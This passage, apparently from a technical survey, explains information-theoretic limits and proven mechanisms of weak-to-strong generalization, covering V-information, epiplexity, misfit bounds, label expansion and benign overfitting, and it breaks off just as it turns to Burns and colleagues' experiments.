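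*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about models that train on their own judgements. Such training mainly made them more confident in solution paths they already had, and the largest gains came from a final round with correct outside feedback. The gap was larger in open-ended reasoning, where the models had trouble distinguishing plausible mistakes from correct solutions. This may explain why Wen and colleagues, who mostly tested choices between two labels, came closer to matching the results of training on correct labels.

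The reply is therefore largely right about skills, but selection also transfers information. A student that knows eight candidate rules does not know which one is correct, and the 3 bits needed to identify it are new to the student. In some tasks, such as learning which poems a particular person likes, those bits are what the developer needs to convey. The reply does not apply to the blood pressure example, because neither the student nor the supervisor had any information about the target until the label was combined with the student's knowledge.

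The supervisor still limits what training can add. If the labels depend on the target and on the student's prior knowledge only through the supervisor, then

I(T;L | P) ≤ I(T;W | P),

so the labels can add at most what the supervisor knows and the student does not. Suppose that pretraining leaves eight rules, and the supervisor can tell only whether the right one is among the first four or the last four. The labels then add one bit, however many of them there are, and the student finishes with 8 of the 10 bits. It can do no better than guess among four rules, with a 25% chance of choosing the right one.

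## Learners with limited computing power

The bounds so far count everything that the labels and the student's prior knowledge could reveal to someone with unlimited computing power. This gives odd results for real learners. The smallest prime factor of 8,633 follows from the rules of arithmetic, so it has zero entropy for anyone who knows those rules. Learning that the factor is 89 therefore provides no information by Shannon's measure, even though most people would need some time to work it out.

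The same is true of mathematics. The axioms already settle whether a statement follows from them, so its truth has zero entropy and a proof conveys no bits. The blog post *From Entropy to Epiplexity (Interestingness Part 2)* (kothasuhas, 2025) considers all the theorems with proofs that Lean, a proof-checking program, would accept. A short program could in principle list them by trying every string of symbols and keeping those that pass, so by the classical measures this whole body of mathematics has very little structure.

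### Usable information

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* limits the observer to a fixed set of predictive models, V, such as all linear models or all neural networks of a certain size. Each model f gives a probability to every possible answer y, either after seeing an input x or without any input. The uncertainty that remains for this observer is

H_V(Y | X) = the lowest average of −log₂ f(y | x) that any model f in V achieves.

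H_V(Y) is the same quantity without an input. Predictive V-information is the difference between them:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

The models must be free to ignore the input, so V-information is never negative. If V contains every possible function, V-information equals mutual information.

Suppose X consists of two independent fair bits, A and B, and Y is A xor B, which is 1 when they differ. Let V be the set of logistic regression models, which take a weighted sum of the inputs and convert it into a probability. Y is uncorrelated with A and with B, so the best such model gives each answer a probability of 0.5. The V-information is therefore zero, although the mutual information is 1 bit. If a processing step replaces X with A xor B, a logistic model can read Y from that single bit, so the V-information rises to 1 bit while the mutual information stays at 1 bit.

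Decryption has the same effect. RSA is a cipher with a public key for encrypting messages and a private key for decrypting them. Let X be a text encrypted with RSA, t the decryption function, Y the text's topic and V a set of language-processing models. Then

I_V(t(X) → Y) > I_V(X → Y) ≈ 0.

The mutual information is the same for both texts, because someone with unlimited computing power could work out the private key from the public one.

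V-information also depends on direction, unlike mutual information. Modern cryptography relies on one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. An observer with limited computing power can learn a great deal about the output of such a function from its input, but very little about the input from the output.

Researchers estimate V-information by training two models, one with the inputs and one with blank inputs, and comparing the probabilities they give to the correct answers on held-out examples. *Data Checklist* (Zhang, Behzad and colleagues, 2024) did this for tweets labelled as hate speech, offensive language or neither. For DistilGPT2, a small language model, the tweets carried 0.649 bits about the label, and a list of offensive words alone carried 0.563 bits. The model could therefore do most of the task by spotting those words.

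Finzi and colleagues object that V limits the time needed to make a prediction but not the time needed to find the right model. For example, if V is the set of all fast programs and every message is encrypted with the same RSA key, then V includes a program with the private key built in. The encrypted texts therefore count as fully usable, even if nobody could find that program.

### When supervisor and student differ in computing power

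A student may work out something from the labels that the supervisor could not. Suppose a supervisor records a planet's position every night but cannot calculate its orbit. A student with more computing power can calculate the orbit from the records, and the data processing inequality still holds.

The supervisor's processing may also make a fact usable for the student. Suppose a supervisor labels each of a set of large numbers with its smallest prime factor, and the student sees the numbers but cannot factor them. The numbers determine the factors, so the labels add no mutual information, yet the student still learns something from every label. The term I(T;L | P,U), which measures what the labels add to the student's prior knowledge P and the unlabelled inputs U, can therefore be zero even when the labels are very helpful.

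A student can even learn a skill that the source of its data never used. Finzi and colleagues quote the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever's example of a murder mystery. To predict the murderer's name where the book reveals it, a model has to solve the case from the clues. The author may have chosen the murderer first and invented clues to fit, without ever making that inference.

Finzi and colleagues tested this idea with sequences of 512 symbols. A program generated each sequence from a random table giving the probability that each of eight symbols would follow another. The model received the table with some parts missing, followed by the sequence. To predict well, it had to use the parts of the table it received and estimate the missing parts from the sequence. Its final loss matched the theoretical best for a model that does both, although the generating program only looked up probabilities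 in the full table. But the program made no mistakes, so the experiment does not show whether a student would overcome a supervisor's errors in this way.

### Epiplexity and time-bounded entropy

V-information requires a target to predict. Finzi and colleagues wanted to measure what a limited observer can learn from data before anyone has chosen a task. They consider programs that assign probabilities to the data X within a time limit τ, and choose the program P* that minimizes

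(length of P in bits) + (average of log₂ 1/P(X)).

The second term is the number of bits needed to encode the data using the program's predictions. Each part of the minimum has its own name:

- epiplexity, S_τ(X), is the length of P*, and measures the structure the observer can find;
- time-bounded entropy, H_τ(X), is the average of log₂ 1/P*(X), and measures what still looks random.

A long series of fair coin tosses has high time-bounded entropy but very low epiplexity, because no program can predict the tosses better than a short one that treats every sequence as equally likely. A string that alternates between 0 and 1 has low values of both. English text has much higher epiplexity, since a good predictor of English has to store a lot of information about the language.

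Nobody can search through every program, so Finzi and colleagues use neural networks and estimate epiplexity from their training. Their simpler method is prequential coding, the scheme in which Alice sends Bob each label using the current model's predictions. The estimate is

Σ (loss on each training example when the model first sees it − final model's loss on that example),

or roughly the area between the loss curve and its final level. If the loss falls in a straight line from 5 bits per token to 3 over a million tokens and then stays there, the area is a million bits. (A token is a word or a fragment of one.) A network that makes no progress has an area of zero, and one that learns everything almost immediately has a very small area. Finzi and colleagues repeat this for different model sizes and amounts of training, and keep the combination with the shortest total description for each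 computing budget.

The formula is almost the same as the one for excess description length, which Donoway and colleagues use to separate elicitation from teaching. The main difference is that Finzi and colleagues start with random weights, so their estimate covers everything the network learns from the data, whereas Donoway and colleagues start with a pretrained model and measure what it gains from one task.

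The area under the loss curve is only a rough estimate, because it comes from subtracting one upper bound from another. Finzi and colleagues also use a more rigorous method called requential coding, in which one network learns from samples that another network generates. The number of bits each step adds depends on how far apart the two networks' predictions are. Requential coding is usually two to ten times slower than the simpler estimate, which is typically several times larger, but the two methods often rank datasets similarly. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) points out that neither method naturally gives a signal for each batch of data that takes little compute and that developers could optimize directly during training.

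### Apparent randomness from a short seed

A pseudorandom generator turns a random seed of k bits into a longer string of n bits. No program that runs in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length) can distinguish this string from a truly random one with more than a negligible advantage, ε. The seed determines the string, so the string's Shannon entropy is at most k. Finzi and colleagues prove that for a polynomial-time observer,

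time-bounded entropy > n − 2 − nε, and epiplexity ≤ c + nε,

where c is a constant. To illustrate, if a 256-bit seed produces a million bits and ε is tiny, Shannon's measure gives at most 256 bits of entropy, but the observer faces almost a million bits of apparent randomness and finds almost no structure.

The proof turns any good predictor into a test for randomness. Suppose a fast program P assigns some n-bit strings a probability of at least 2^−(n−t), which saves at least t bits when encoding them. Probabilities sum to 1, so there are at most 2^(n−t) such strings, a fraction of at most 2^−t of all n-bit strings. If the generator produced them much more often, checking for them would distinguish its output from random strings. The chance of saving at least t bits on its output is therefore at most 2^−t + ε. Summing over t from 1 to n bounds the average saving by 1 + nε bits. The epiplexity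 must then be small, because a short program that assigns all strings equal probability already achieves a total of n + c bits.

The theorem assumes that pseudorandom generators exist, which cryptographers believe but have not proved. *Why Code, Why Now* (2026) takes the theorem as formal support for the idea that observation alone may not be enough to learn a rule, even one a computer can easily follow. For example, a supervisor with a secret key could label inputs using a pseudorandom rule. Enough labels would determine the key, so the mutual information would be high, but a student with realistic computing power could not predict the next label. The data processing inequality may therefore set a ceiling far above what a real student can reach.

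### Three rules for a row of cells

Computation can also produce structure that a limited observer can learn. Finzi and colleagues showed this with elementary cellular automata, which are rows of cells, each 0 or 1. The same rule, one of 256 possible, sets every cell's next value based on its current value and those of its two neighbours.

For each rule, Finzi and colleagues trained transformers (the type of neural network behind most language models) of many sizes to predict what a row of 64 cells would become 48 steps later. They first ran the automaton for 1,000 steps from a random start to avoid its less interesting early behaviour. They estimated both quantities for a dataset of 100 million tokens. The first row always determines the second, so the conditional Shannon entropy is zero for every rule.

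| Rule | New value of each cell | Training loss | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | opposite of the left neighbour | quickly reached its best level | low | low |
| 30 | left neighbour xor (cell or right neighbour) | made no progress | high | low |
| 54 | cell xor (left neighbour or right neighbour) | kept falling with more computation | medium | high |

Rule 15 is easy to predict because each step shifts the row one place to the right and flips every cell, and over 48 steps the flips cancel out, leaving only a shift of 48 places. Rule 30's output looks random to the networks. Rule 54 produces complicated behaviour that a network can partly learn to predict. The three generating programs have almost the same length and use the same amount of computation, so neither length nor computation explains the difference in difficulty.

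Epiplexity usually grows with the observer's computing budget, but a second experiment with rule 54 was an exception. Some networks predicted the row 64 steps ahead directly, while others wrote out the row after every four steps. With small budgets, the direct networks did better, and epiplexity rose with more computation. Finzi and colleagues suggest that these networks were learning about gliders, which are patterns that travel along the row, and what happens when they collide. Above a certain budget, epiplexity fell sharply and the step-by-step networks suddenly did better, probably because they had learned to apply the short rule repeatedly.

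### Where AlphaZero's knowledge came from

Finzi and colleagues use this result to explain where the game-playing program AlphaZero got its knowledge. The rules of chess take up a few hundred bytes, but AlphaZero's networks have tens of millions of parameters.

They answer that the computation itself produced the information. A player with unlimited time could use minimax, which follows every possible line of play to the end and chooses the move with the best guaranteed result. The program for this is short, so perfect play contains little information for such a player. But minimax's running time grows exponentially with the size of the board. A player with limited time needs shortcuts, such as knowing how much each piece is worth in different positions, and a program with many shortcuts is long.

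This explanation relies on the analogy with cellular automata, not on a measurement of AlphaZero's epiplexity. The parameter count is also a poor guide to how much the networks learned, because, as Finzi and colleagues warn, storing a network's weights directly can greatly overstate their information. But the explanation fits the data processing inequality, which again reduces to 0 ≤ 0 because the rules determine the best move in every position. Beyond the rules, AlphaZero needed only enough computation to use them. Some synthetic data and the verdicts of proof checkers can help a model for the same reason.

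### Whether computation violates the inequality

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* says that computation can create V-information "in violation of the data processing inequality". *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) says the same about decryption. Zhang and colleagues accept that processing an input can raise its V-information, but say this does not violate the inequality because the processing only makes existing information more usable.

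The two sides agree about what happens in the decryption example. The theorem is about mutual information, which decryption leaves unchanged. The two-bit example proves that the same claim about V-information is false, but this does not contradict the theorem.

The original theorem even limits V-information in ordinary classification. Suppose V includes every constant prediction, so that H_V(Y) = H(Y). No model can predict better than the true probabilities, so H_V(Y | X) is at least H(Y | X). It follows that

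I_V(t(X) → Y) ≤ I(t(X);Y) ≤ I(X;Y).

Processing can therefore increase the usable information, but only up to the original mutual information. This supports Zhang and colleagues' description.

In a blog post, lydianottingham argues that new information enters through the choice of processing function. The post discusses Pimentel and Cotterell's example of a function that subtracts a distribution's true mean, which the observer would not know, from each data point. The objection is right about this case, since the function contains side information. It also applies to features from a pretrained network, which reflect the data that the network learned from. It is less convincing for RSA, because the public key already determines the private one, so giving someone the decryption function saves them an enormous amount of computation but gives them no new information.

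Epiplexity raises a separate question, because it does not measure information about a source. Finzi and colleagues discuss the data processing inequality together with a second classical result, that a deterministic function cannot increase entropy (H(f(X)) ≤ H(X)). Their theorem on pseudorandom generators shows that the second result fails if time-bounded entropy replaces Shannon entropy. It does not show that the generator's output contains more information than the seed does about anything that came before the seed. *Destruction is a General Strategy to Learn Generation* (2026) makes the same distinction, arguing that information created along a chain is irrelevant to earlier messages.

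*Financial Epiplexity* (2026) examines how epiplexity depends on what the observer already knows. In its example, a risk model learns about market crises from a simulator. The model sees simulated prices but not the simulator's code, so it has a lot to discover. If it receives the code, the epiplexity of the prices can collapse, though presumably only when the model has enough computing power to run the code. A network that knew rule 54 but lacked the time to apply it 64 times would still need to learn about gliders.

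### What more computation cannot supply

Data can have high epiplexity even if its structure is irrelevant to the student's target. Finzi and colleagues trained models on chess games written with the moves either before or after the final board position. Both versions contain the same Shannon information, but putting the board first gave higher epiplexity, probably because the model had to infer how the game could have reached that position. After further training on 50,000 examples of each new task, the board-first model was much better at judging which side was ahead and by how much, but only about as accurate as the other model on chess puzzles.

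*Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) distinguishes two meanings of epiplexity. The first is the description length that Finzi and colleagues defined, and the second is the mutual information between what an agent has learned and a chosen variable in its environment. If the variable is the target T and the agent is the student Z, the second is I(T;Z), so the data processing inequality applies to it.

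More computation also cannot give the student facts that none of its sources contain. Leonid Levin's *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories* (2026) proves a version of this for individual strings, without needing a probability distribution over targets. Processing one string, with or without randomness, cannot significantly increase its information about another.

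Grosso, Mikuni and Heinrich (2026), in *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?*, apply both ideas to physics. Running a simulation can make hidden structure accessible to a limited learner, but a larger model cannot recover what a detector never recorded. *Toward Personal Intelligence Through Cooperative Observation* (2026) similarly argues that an AI assistant with a better model can make more use of what a user's history reveals, but cannot add anything about the user to that history. *Wide Learning* (2026) distinguishes between learning that draws better conclusions from existing evidence and learning that gives access to new evidence, for example by making new experiments possible.

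## Theorems on when a student beats its supervisor

A student's answer can carry less information about the target than its supervisor's and still have a lower error. Suppose the target is the point (T, 0), where T is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 8. The supervisor answers (T − e, e), where e is 1 or −1 with equal probability. If T = 3 and e = 1, the supervisor answers (2, 1). The two coordinates add up to T, so the answer carries all 3 bits about the target. A student that sets the second coordinate to zero answers (2, 0), which carries only 2.25 bits. But the student's squared distance from the target is 1, compared with 2 for the supervisor.

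By discarding an error, the student has also lost information about the error in the other coordinate. The supervisor wasn't using that information, so losing it did no harm. Most theorems about weak-to-strong generalization describe a filter of this kind. They differ in what makes the student discard the supervisor's errors and keep its correct answers.

### The misfit theorem

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied regression, in which the answer to each input is a number. One can then treat a function as a point with one coordinate for every possible input, and measure the distance between two functions by their average squared difference:

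d(f, g) = average over inputs x of (f(x) − g(x))².

Let t be the target function, w the supervisor's function and z the trained student's. V is the set of all functions that the student could reach by fine-tuning. The theorem assumes that

- V is convex, so any weighted average of two functions in V is also in V;
- V contains the target t;
- training finds the function in V that is closest to w.

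It follows that

d(z, t) ≤ d(w, t) − d(z, w).

The last term is the misfit, the student's remaining disagreement with the supervisor. The student's error is therefore lower than the supervisor's by at least the misfit. V is convex if, for example, the developer trains only the last linear layer of a network, because V then consists of all weighted sums of fixed features.

The proof relies on the fact that the student cannot get closer to the supervisor by moving towards the target.

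1. Writing t − w as (t − z) + (z − w) and squaring gives d(w, t) = d(z, t) + d(z, w) + 2C, where C is the average of (t(x) − z(x))(z(x) − w(x)).
2. For any r between 0 and 1, the function z + r(t − z) is a weighted average of z and t, so it is in V.
3. Its distance from w is d(z, w) + 2rC + r²d(z, t). This cannot be less than d(z, w), because z is the function in V closest to w.
4. So 2C + r·d(z, t) ≥ 0 for every such r. Letting r shrink to zero gives C ≥ 0.
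5. Dropping 2C from line 1 gives d(w, t) ≥ d(z, t) + d(z, w), which is the theorem.

In the opening example, V is the horizontal axis. The target is (3, 0), the supervisor's label is (2, 1), and the closest point on the axis is (2, 0). The supervisor's error is 2, the misfit is 1 and the student's error is 1. Training removes the vertical part of the supervisor's error but leaves the horizontal part, and more labels from the same supervisor would not remove it. If the supervisor's label were (7, 1), the misfit would still be 1, but the student's error would be 16. The misfit measures how much the student improves on the supervisor, but it is a poor guide to the student's accuracy.

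The student gets what the supervisor lacks from the assumption that V contains the target. Whether this assumption adds information about the target depends on the prior, but the data processing inequality holds either way. If every possible target lies on the horizontal axis, knowing the axis adds no information about the target, and the student only makes better use of the supervisor's answer. If the target was equally likely to lie on either axis and pretraining revealed which, the axis is one bit of prior knowledge P, and the student's information about the target is at most I(T;W,P).

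Without this assumption, the misfit can be a loss. If the target is (3, 1) and the supervisor gets it exactly right, a student confined to the horizontal axis answers (3, 0), so the misfit of 1 is all error. Charikar and colleagues saw this reversal when they swapped the two models' roles in simulations. A large misfit is therefore a good sign only if the student's features suit the task better than the supervisor's. A larger model does not always have better features. When Charikar and colleagues cut the pretraining data from ten tasks with 2,000 examples each to five tasks with 250 each, a two-layer network learned better features than an eight-layer one.

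Real students can only approximate the target, and they train on a limited number of labels. If the best function in V is at distance ε from the target and the student trains on n labels, the bound has extra terms proportional to √ε and 1/n^(1/4). Making the second term ten times smaller takes 10,000 times as many labels.

These terms can matter in practice. In one test, eight small models each supervised a larger pretrained chemistry model in predicting how readily molecules dissolve in fat. The students' errors ranged from 1.07 to 1.24, and each exceeded the supervisor's error minus the misfit by between 0.04 and 0.17. Even so, the supervisor with the smallest error minus misfit produced the best student. The bound can therefore help a developer choose among supervisors, although calculating their errors requires some correct labels.

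### Other measures of error

Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy instead of squared error. In 2025 Mulgund and Pabbaraju extended the misfit theorem to Bregman divergences, a family of error measures. A Bregman divergence starts from a convex curve φ and measures the gap at x between the curve and its tangent at y:

D(x, y) = φ(x) − φ(y) − φ′(y)(x − y).

When φ(x) = x², this is the squared difference, and a version for several variables gives relative entropy. The extension still requires a convex set of functions. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* that ordinary classification networks violate this requirement.

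Xu and colleagues do without convexity, and without the assumption that the student can represent the target. They average over the randomness in training, so the supervisor and the student both vary from run to run. For squared error, their result is

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit + 2√(student's error × G).

G is the average squared distance between the student's prediction and the mean prediction of all the supervisors that could have produced that student. If G is zero, the student's prediction equals that mean, so it removes the supervisors' chance variation (variance) but keeps their bias, the error that remains after averaging. The student needs no outside information to do this, because it only processes the supervisor's predictions.

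Xu and colleagues give an example with linear supervisors in which G shrinks to zero as the student grows. The misfit approaches B(1 − γ), where B is the variance of the supervisors' weights and γ is the number of labels divided by the number of input coordinates. The example is extreme because the supervisors' predictions are nearly all noise and have almost no shared component. A student that always answered zero would gain B, which is even more than the student in the example gains.

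For relative entropy, Xu and colleagues conclude that confident predictions help the student. Suppose the supervisor gives "positive" a probability of 0.7 and the student gives it 0.9. If the true probability is 0.9, the student's expected loss is 0.168 bits lower than the supervisor's, which equals the misfit. If the true probability is 0.7, the student's expected loss is 0.222 bits higher. So confidence helps when the supervisor is underconfident and can hurt otherwise.

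### Correcting labels through similar inputs

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) explains how a student classifier can correct its supervisor's wrong labels by using similarities between inputs. In the paper's example, the supervisor is a simple rule that labels a film review positive if "incredible" occurs more often than "horrible", and negative if "horrible" occurs more often. If the counts are equal, it gives no label.

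A student that only counts words can fit these labels perfectly by relying on the same two words, but it then repeats every mistake and can only guess on the unlabelled reviews. A student with a pretrained representation of meaning tends to give a review and its paraphrases the same answer. If many paraphrases of a wrongly labelled review have correct labels, the student cannot reproduce the wrong label without also getting those paraphrases wrong, which would increase its disagreement with the weak labels.

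The strength of this effect depends on the expansion constant, c. Take the labelled reviews that share a true answer, and let α be the fraction with the wrong label. Suppose the student is right on a fraction u of the correctly labelled ones. Expansion means that, unless u is very small, these reviews have paraphrases among more than a fraction c·u of the wrongly labelled ones. If the student gives neighbouring reviews the same answer and its disagreement with the labels is not too large, then

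true error ≤ disagreement with the weak labels + α(1 − 1.5c).

Another term covers reviews on which the student is inconsistent. When c = 0, the formula implies only that the two sources of error can add up. The student is guaranteed to beat the supervisor if its disagreement with the labels is less than 1.5cα.

Lang and colleagues tested this on reviews from the film website IMDb. The figures for the student are the worst of five runs.

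| True answer | Supervisor's error (α) | Expansion (c) | Student's disagreement | Limit for a guaranteed gain (1.5cα) | Student's true error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| negative | 0.11 | 0.85 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| positive | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.35 |

The student corrected most of the wrong labels on negative reviews but did slightly worse than the supervisor on positive ones, as the formula allows. The values of c are only estimates, because Lang and colleagues used a heuristic to search for the set of reviews with the worst expansion. Finding that set exactly is computationally intractable.

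They also bound the error on reviews that the supervisor left unlabelled. In the simplest case, where c = 1 and the student is fully consistent, the bound is

error on unlabelled inputs ≤ (disagreement with the weak labels − α)/(1 − 2α).

If 30% of the labels are wrong and the student disagrees with 34% of them, its error on unlabelled reviews is at most 0.04/0.4 = 10%. Angluin and Laird used the same arithmetic for random label noise. Here the supervisor's mistakes are systematic, but the connections between labelled and unlabelled reviews make these mistakes behave like random ones. In the IMDb test, the student was wrong on at most 16% of unlabelled negative reviews and 29% of unlabelled positive ones, although the supervisor had labelled none of them.

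The supervisor's rule contains nothing about which texts mean the same. The student has that knowledge from pretraining, so it is part of P.

### A supervisor close to random guessing

*Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (Wu and Sahai, 2025) proves that a student can succeed even if its supervisor is barely better than random guessing. The student can represent the supervisor's rule exactly, so limited capacity does not explain the result.

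The task is a yes-or-no question whose answer depends on one hidden direction in the input features. Both models' features emphasize a small group of directions that includes the right one, but the student's features emphasize the group more. The supervisor trains on n correct labels, and the student trains on a larger number m of the supervisor's labels. Each model uses the smallest weights that fit all its labels exactly.

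The student's accuracy on new inputs is

1/2 + (1/π) arctan(λ),

where λ compares the contribution of the true direction to the student's score with the contribution of everything else. A λ of 0.1 gives an accuracy of 53%, and a λ of 10 gives 97%. As n grows, λ tends either to zero or to infinity, depending on how fast m grows.

For example, suppose both models have n² features and n^0.2 favoured directions. Let these directions account for a share 1/n of the total variance in the student's features, but only 1/n^1.5 in the supervisor's. The theorem gives a threshold of n^1.1 labels. As n grows, the student's accuracy approaches 50% if it has n^1.05 labels and 100% if it has n^1.15, while the supervisor's accuracy approaches 50% in both cases. In simulations with n = 50, the student's accuracy rose gradually with the number of labels, because the sharp change appears only in the limit.

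In what statisticians call benign overfitting, the student fits every wrong label in its training set by spreading small weights over a very large number of irrelevant features. On a new input, the contributions of these features largely cancel. Meanwhile, many labels each shift the student's weights slightly toward the true direction, and these shifts add up.

The supervisor's labels contain a weak but consistent signal about the true direction, and the student's better features let it use that signal to succeed where the supervisor fails. If both models had the same features, the student could succeed only where the supervisor already did. So in this setting, a model cannot go from guessing to near-perfect accuracy by training on its own labels.

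### Regularization and pretrained features

A student can also make up for a mistake in how the supervisor was trained. Ridge regression fits a linear rule by minimizing the average squared error plus a regularization penalty, λ times the sum of the squared weights. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) proves that a student trained with a suitable penalty can beat a supervisor whose penalty was too small. Under the paper's assumptions, a student with the same kind of penalty never beats a supervisor whose penalty was optimal or too large.

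Take a supervisor with 500 input features that trains on 2,000 noisy examples without a penalty. If the noise has variance 1 and the squares of the true weights sum to 1, the supervisor's error, beyond the unavoidable noise, is about 1/3. A student with unlimited inputs and a penalty of λ = 1/3 ends up with exactly 3/4 of each of the supervisor's weights. Its error is

(1/4)² × 1 + (3/4)² × 1/3 = 0.25,

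where the first term is lost signal and the second is the remaining noise. Anyone could recover the supervisor's weights by multiplying the student's by 4/3, so the two models carry exactly the same information about the target. The student does better because its training reflects the knowledge that the true weights are small. With the best penalty, the supervisor would have reached an error of about 0.236 by itself.

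A student with better pretraining can beat even an optimally regularized supervisor. Moniri and Hassani model the better pretraining as a weaker penalty along one direction that the student has already learned. The benefit grows with the square of that direction's correlation with the target. In their simulations, the student never beat the supervisor when this correlation was low, but did for some penalties when it was high.

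Moniri and Hassani's last model combines different skills. Holding a conversation in an unfamiliar language, for example, requires vocabulary, grammar and logical reasoning. Vocabulary is easy to learn but specific to the language, whereas reasoning is hard to learn but useful for many tasks. The supervisor learns only the easy part. The student already has the hard part of the target from pretraining (P) and learns the easy part from the supervisor's labels (L). The theorem shows that after one training step the student's weights reflect both parts. It does not calculate the student's error, and Moniri and Hassani warn that long training on the weak labels could make the student forget the hard part.

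### Early learning and later decline

A student can beat its supervisor when the inputs contain information that the supervisor can't use. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) studies simplified images made of patches that contain easy signals, hard signals or noise. The supervisor is a linear model that can use only the easy signals. It labels images with an easy signal almost perfectly, including those that also have a hard signal, and guesses on images that have only hard signals. The student, a two-layer network, learns what the hard signals mean from the images that contain both.

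This student has no pretraining. The inputs U show which hard signals occur with which easy ones, and the labels L show which answer the easy signals indicate. U and L together can therefore give the student more information about the target than the supervisor has.

In one experiment, 30% of the images had only hard signals, and the supervisor's accuracy was 85.1%. The result depended on the number of labels:

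- With 75 labels, the student fitted them all but was only about as accurate as the supervisor on new images.
- With 2,000 labels, it again fitted them all, but it did better than the supervisor.
- With 20,000 labels, its accuracy on new images rose to nearly 100% early in training, while it still disagreed with roughly 15% of the labels. Its accuracy then fell as it fitted the rest.

Oh and colleagues prove that the early success occurs when labels are abundant. At that early stage, the student gives the true answer for every training image, including the mislabelled ones. They observed the later decline but did not prove it. They attribute it to examples having less influence on training once the student fits them well, so that the wrong labels come to dominate.

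Suppose there are three correct labels for every wrong one, and the student gives the true answer probability q on every image. With the usual logistic loss, the correct labels together push q up in proportion to 3(1 − q), and the wrong ones push it down in proportion to q. The upward push is stronger until q reaches 0.75. After that, the student can reduce its training loss further only by treating the mislabelled images differently from the rest, which means learning the supervisor's errors.

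A developer who tracks only the student's agreement with the weak labels would miss the decline in true accuracy, because agreement keeps rising. Stopping at the right moment requires some correct labels or another sign of true accuracy.

Oh and colleagues also tested modified images of handwritten digits. The student was 1.4 percentage points less accurate than the supervisor with 500 labels, 2.4 points more accurate with 1,000, and 0.7 points more accurate with 2,500. This pattern fits the theory, but results varied enough between runs that the decline in the student's advantage from 1,000 to 2,500 labels is uncertain.

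Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Strong Model?*, describe a related filter in linear regression. A limited run of stochastic gradient descent learns the directions in which the inputs vary most and barely changes the others. This can remove some of the noise that the supervisor's own training introduced.

### The number of labels as a filter

Zeinalpour and Najafi prove that limiting the number of labels can filter out the supervisor's errors without early stopping, a penalty or better features. In their linear model, the inputs have p coordinates, and the student chooses the smallest weights that fit m labels exactly. The student therefore learns only the part of the supervisor's weights that lies in the space spanned by its m training inputs. If m is at least p, the inputs span the whole space and the student copies the supervisor exactly.

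With fewer labels, the student keeps only a share of the supervisor's weight in each direction. The shares add up to m on average and are larger in directions where the inputs vary more. The student improves on the supervisor if this shrinkage removes more noise than signal. With no extra information about the target, the student benefits only if the target matches the student's bias toward high-variance directions.

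In simulations with 400 coordinates, moderate noise and a supervisor trained on 200 examples, the student began to beat the supervisor at about 17 labels. When the variance fell more steeply from one direction to the next, the student needed about 38. With the steeper fall and more noise, the student won with one or two labels, lost with 3 to 29, and won again with 30 or more. In every case the student's advantage shrank towards zero as the number of labels approached 400.

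Zeinalpour and Najafi state that no gain is possible if the inputs vary equally in all directions. This is true in their model when p is large, because the signal grows with p while the noise stays fixed, but it is not true in general. For example, if a supervisor's weights were pure noise, a student that dropped any part of them would improve.

Their second model gives the student more features than the supervisor. Each feature is a random mixture of the coordinates, and the target depends only on a few coordinates with high variance. For 400 coordinates, of which 20 matter, a supervisor with 16 features and a student with 320, their formulas give these approximate ranges:

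| Number of labels | Student compared with supervisor |
|---|---|
| fewer than 45 | worse |
| 45 to 143 | better |
| 144 to 648 | worse |
| 649 or more | better |

The number of labels or the number of student features, whichever is smaller, determines how much of the supervisor's error reaches the student. Zeinalpour and Najafi call the scarcer one the active bottleneck. The student has 320 features, so above 320 labels the features are the bottleneck, and further labels only make the student's estimates more stable. The student does worst near 320 labels, where it has just enough features to fit every label and its weights become very unstable. With more than 400 features and more than 400 labels, nothing would filter out the supervisor's errors, and the student would copy the supervisor.

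### When the student can fit the supervisor's errors

In the misfit theorem, making a student more flexible enlarges the set V, which makes V more likely to contain the target but also more likely to contain the supervisor's errors. In the opening example, a student that can move anywhere in the plane can reach the target at (3, 0), but training leads it to the supervisor's answer at (2, 1). The misfit is then zero and the student gains nothing. The expansion bound stops helping for a similar reason. A student that fits every wrong label has to give different answers to similar inputs, and the bound's extra term for inconsistency removes the guarantee.

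Fitting the training labels is less harmful than matching the supervisor on new inputs. On a yes-or-no task, the student can beat the supervisor only if the two disagree on some new inputs, because its error rate can be lower by at most the rate at which they disagree. Wu and Sahai's successful student agrees with the supervisor on every training input but disagrees on about half of the new ones. They expect the student's advantage to disappear once the labels far outnumber the features, because the student then has to imitate the supervisor everywhere.

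A strong student will therefore learn to imitate a weak supervisor if it can represent the supervisor and trains to convergence on unlimited labels. Zeinalpour and Najafi cite evidence that this also happens in language models. Busbridge and colleagues found in 2025 that adding more labels from the supervisor eventually removed the student's advantage, even when the student was much more capable.

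## Experiments with weak supervisors and strong students

Most experiments on weak supervision stop long before the student has seen enough labels to copy its supervisor. The standard design comes from Burns and colleagues, who first published their results in December 2023, when GPT-4 was OpenAI's strongest model. All their models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest took about ten million times as much computation to pretrain as the smallest.

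For each task, they trained a small supervisor and a large student in the usual way. They also fine-tuned another copy of the large model on correct answers to estimate how well the student could have done. They call this copy's performance the ceiling.

They then calculated the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (ceiling − supervisor's accuracy).

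If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 72% and the ceiling model 90%, PGR is (72 − 60)/(90 − 60) = 0.4. A PGR of 1 means that the weak labels worked as well as correct ones, though the student may still make mistakes.

The objection from Somerstep and colleagues applies to this measure. If the large model in the example could already reach 75% with a good prompt, the weak labels made the model worse, but PGR is still 40%.

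### Results on three kinds of task

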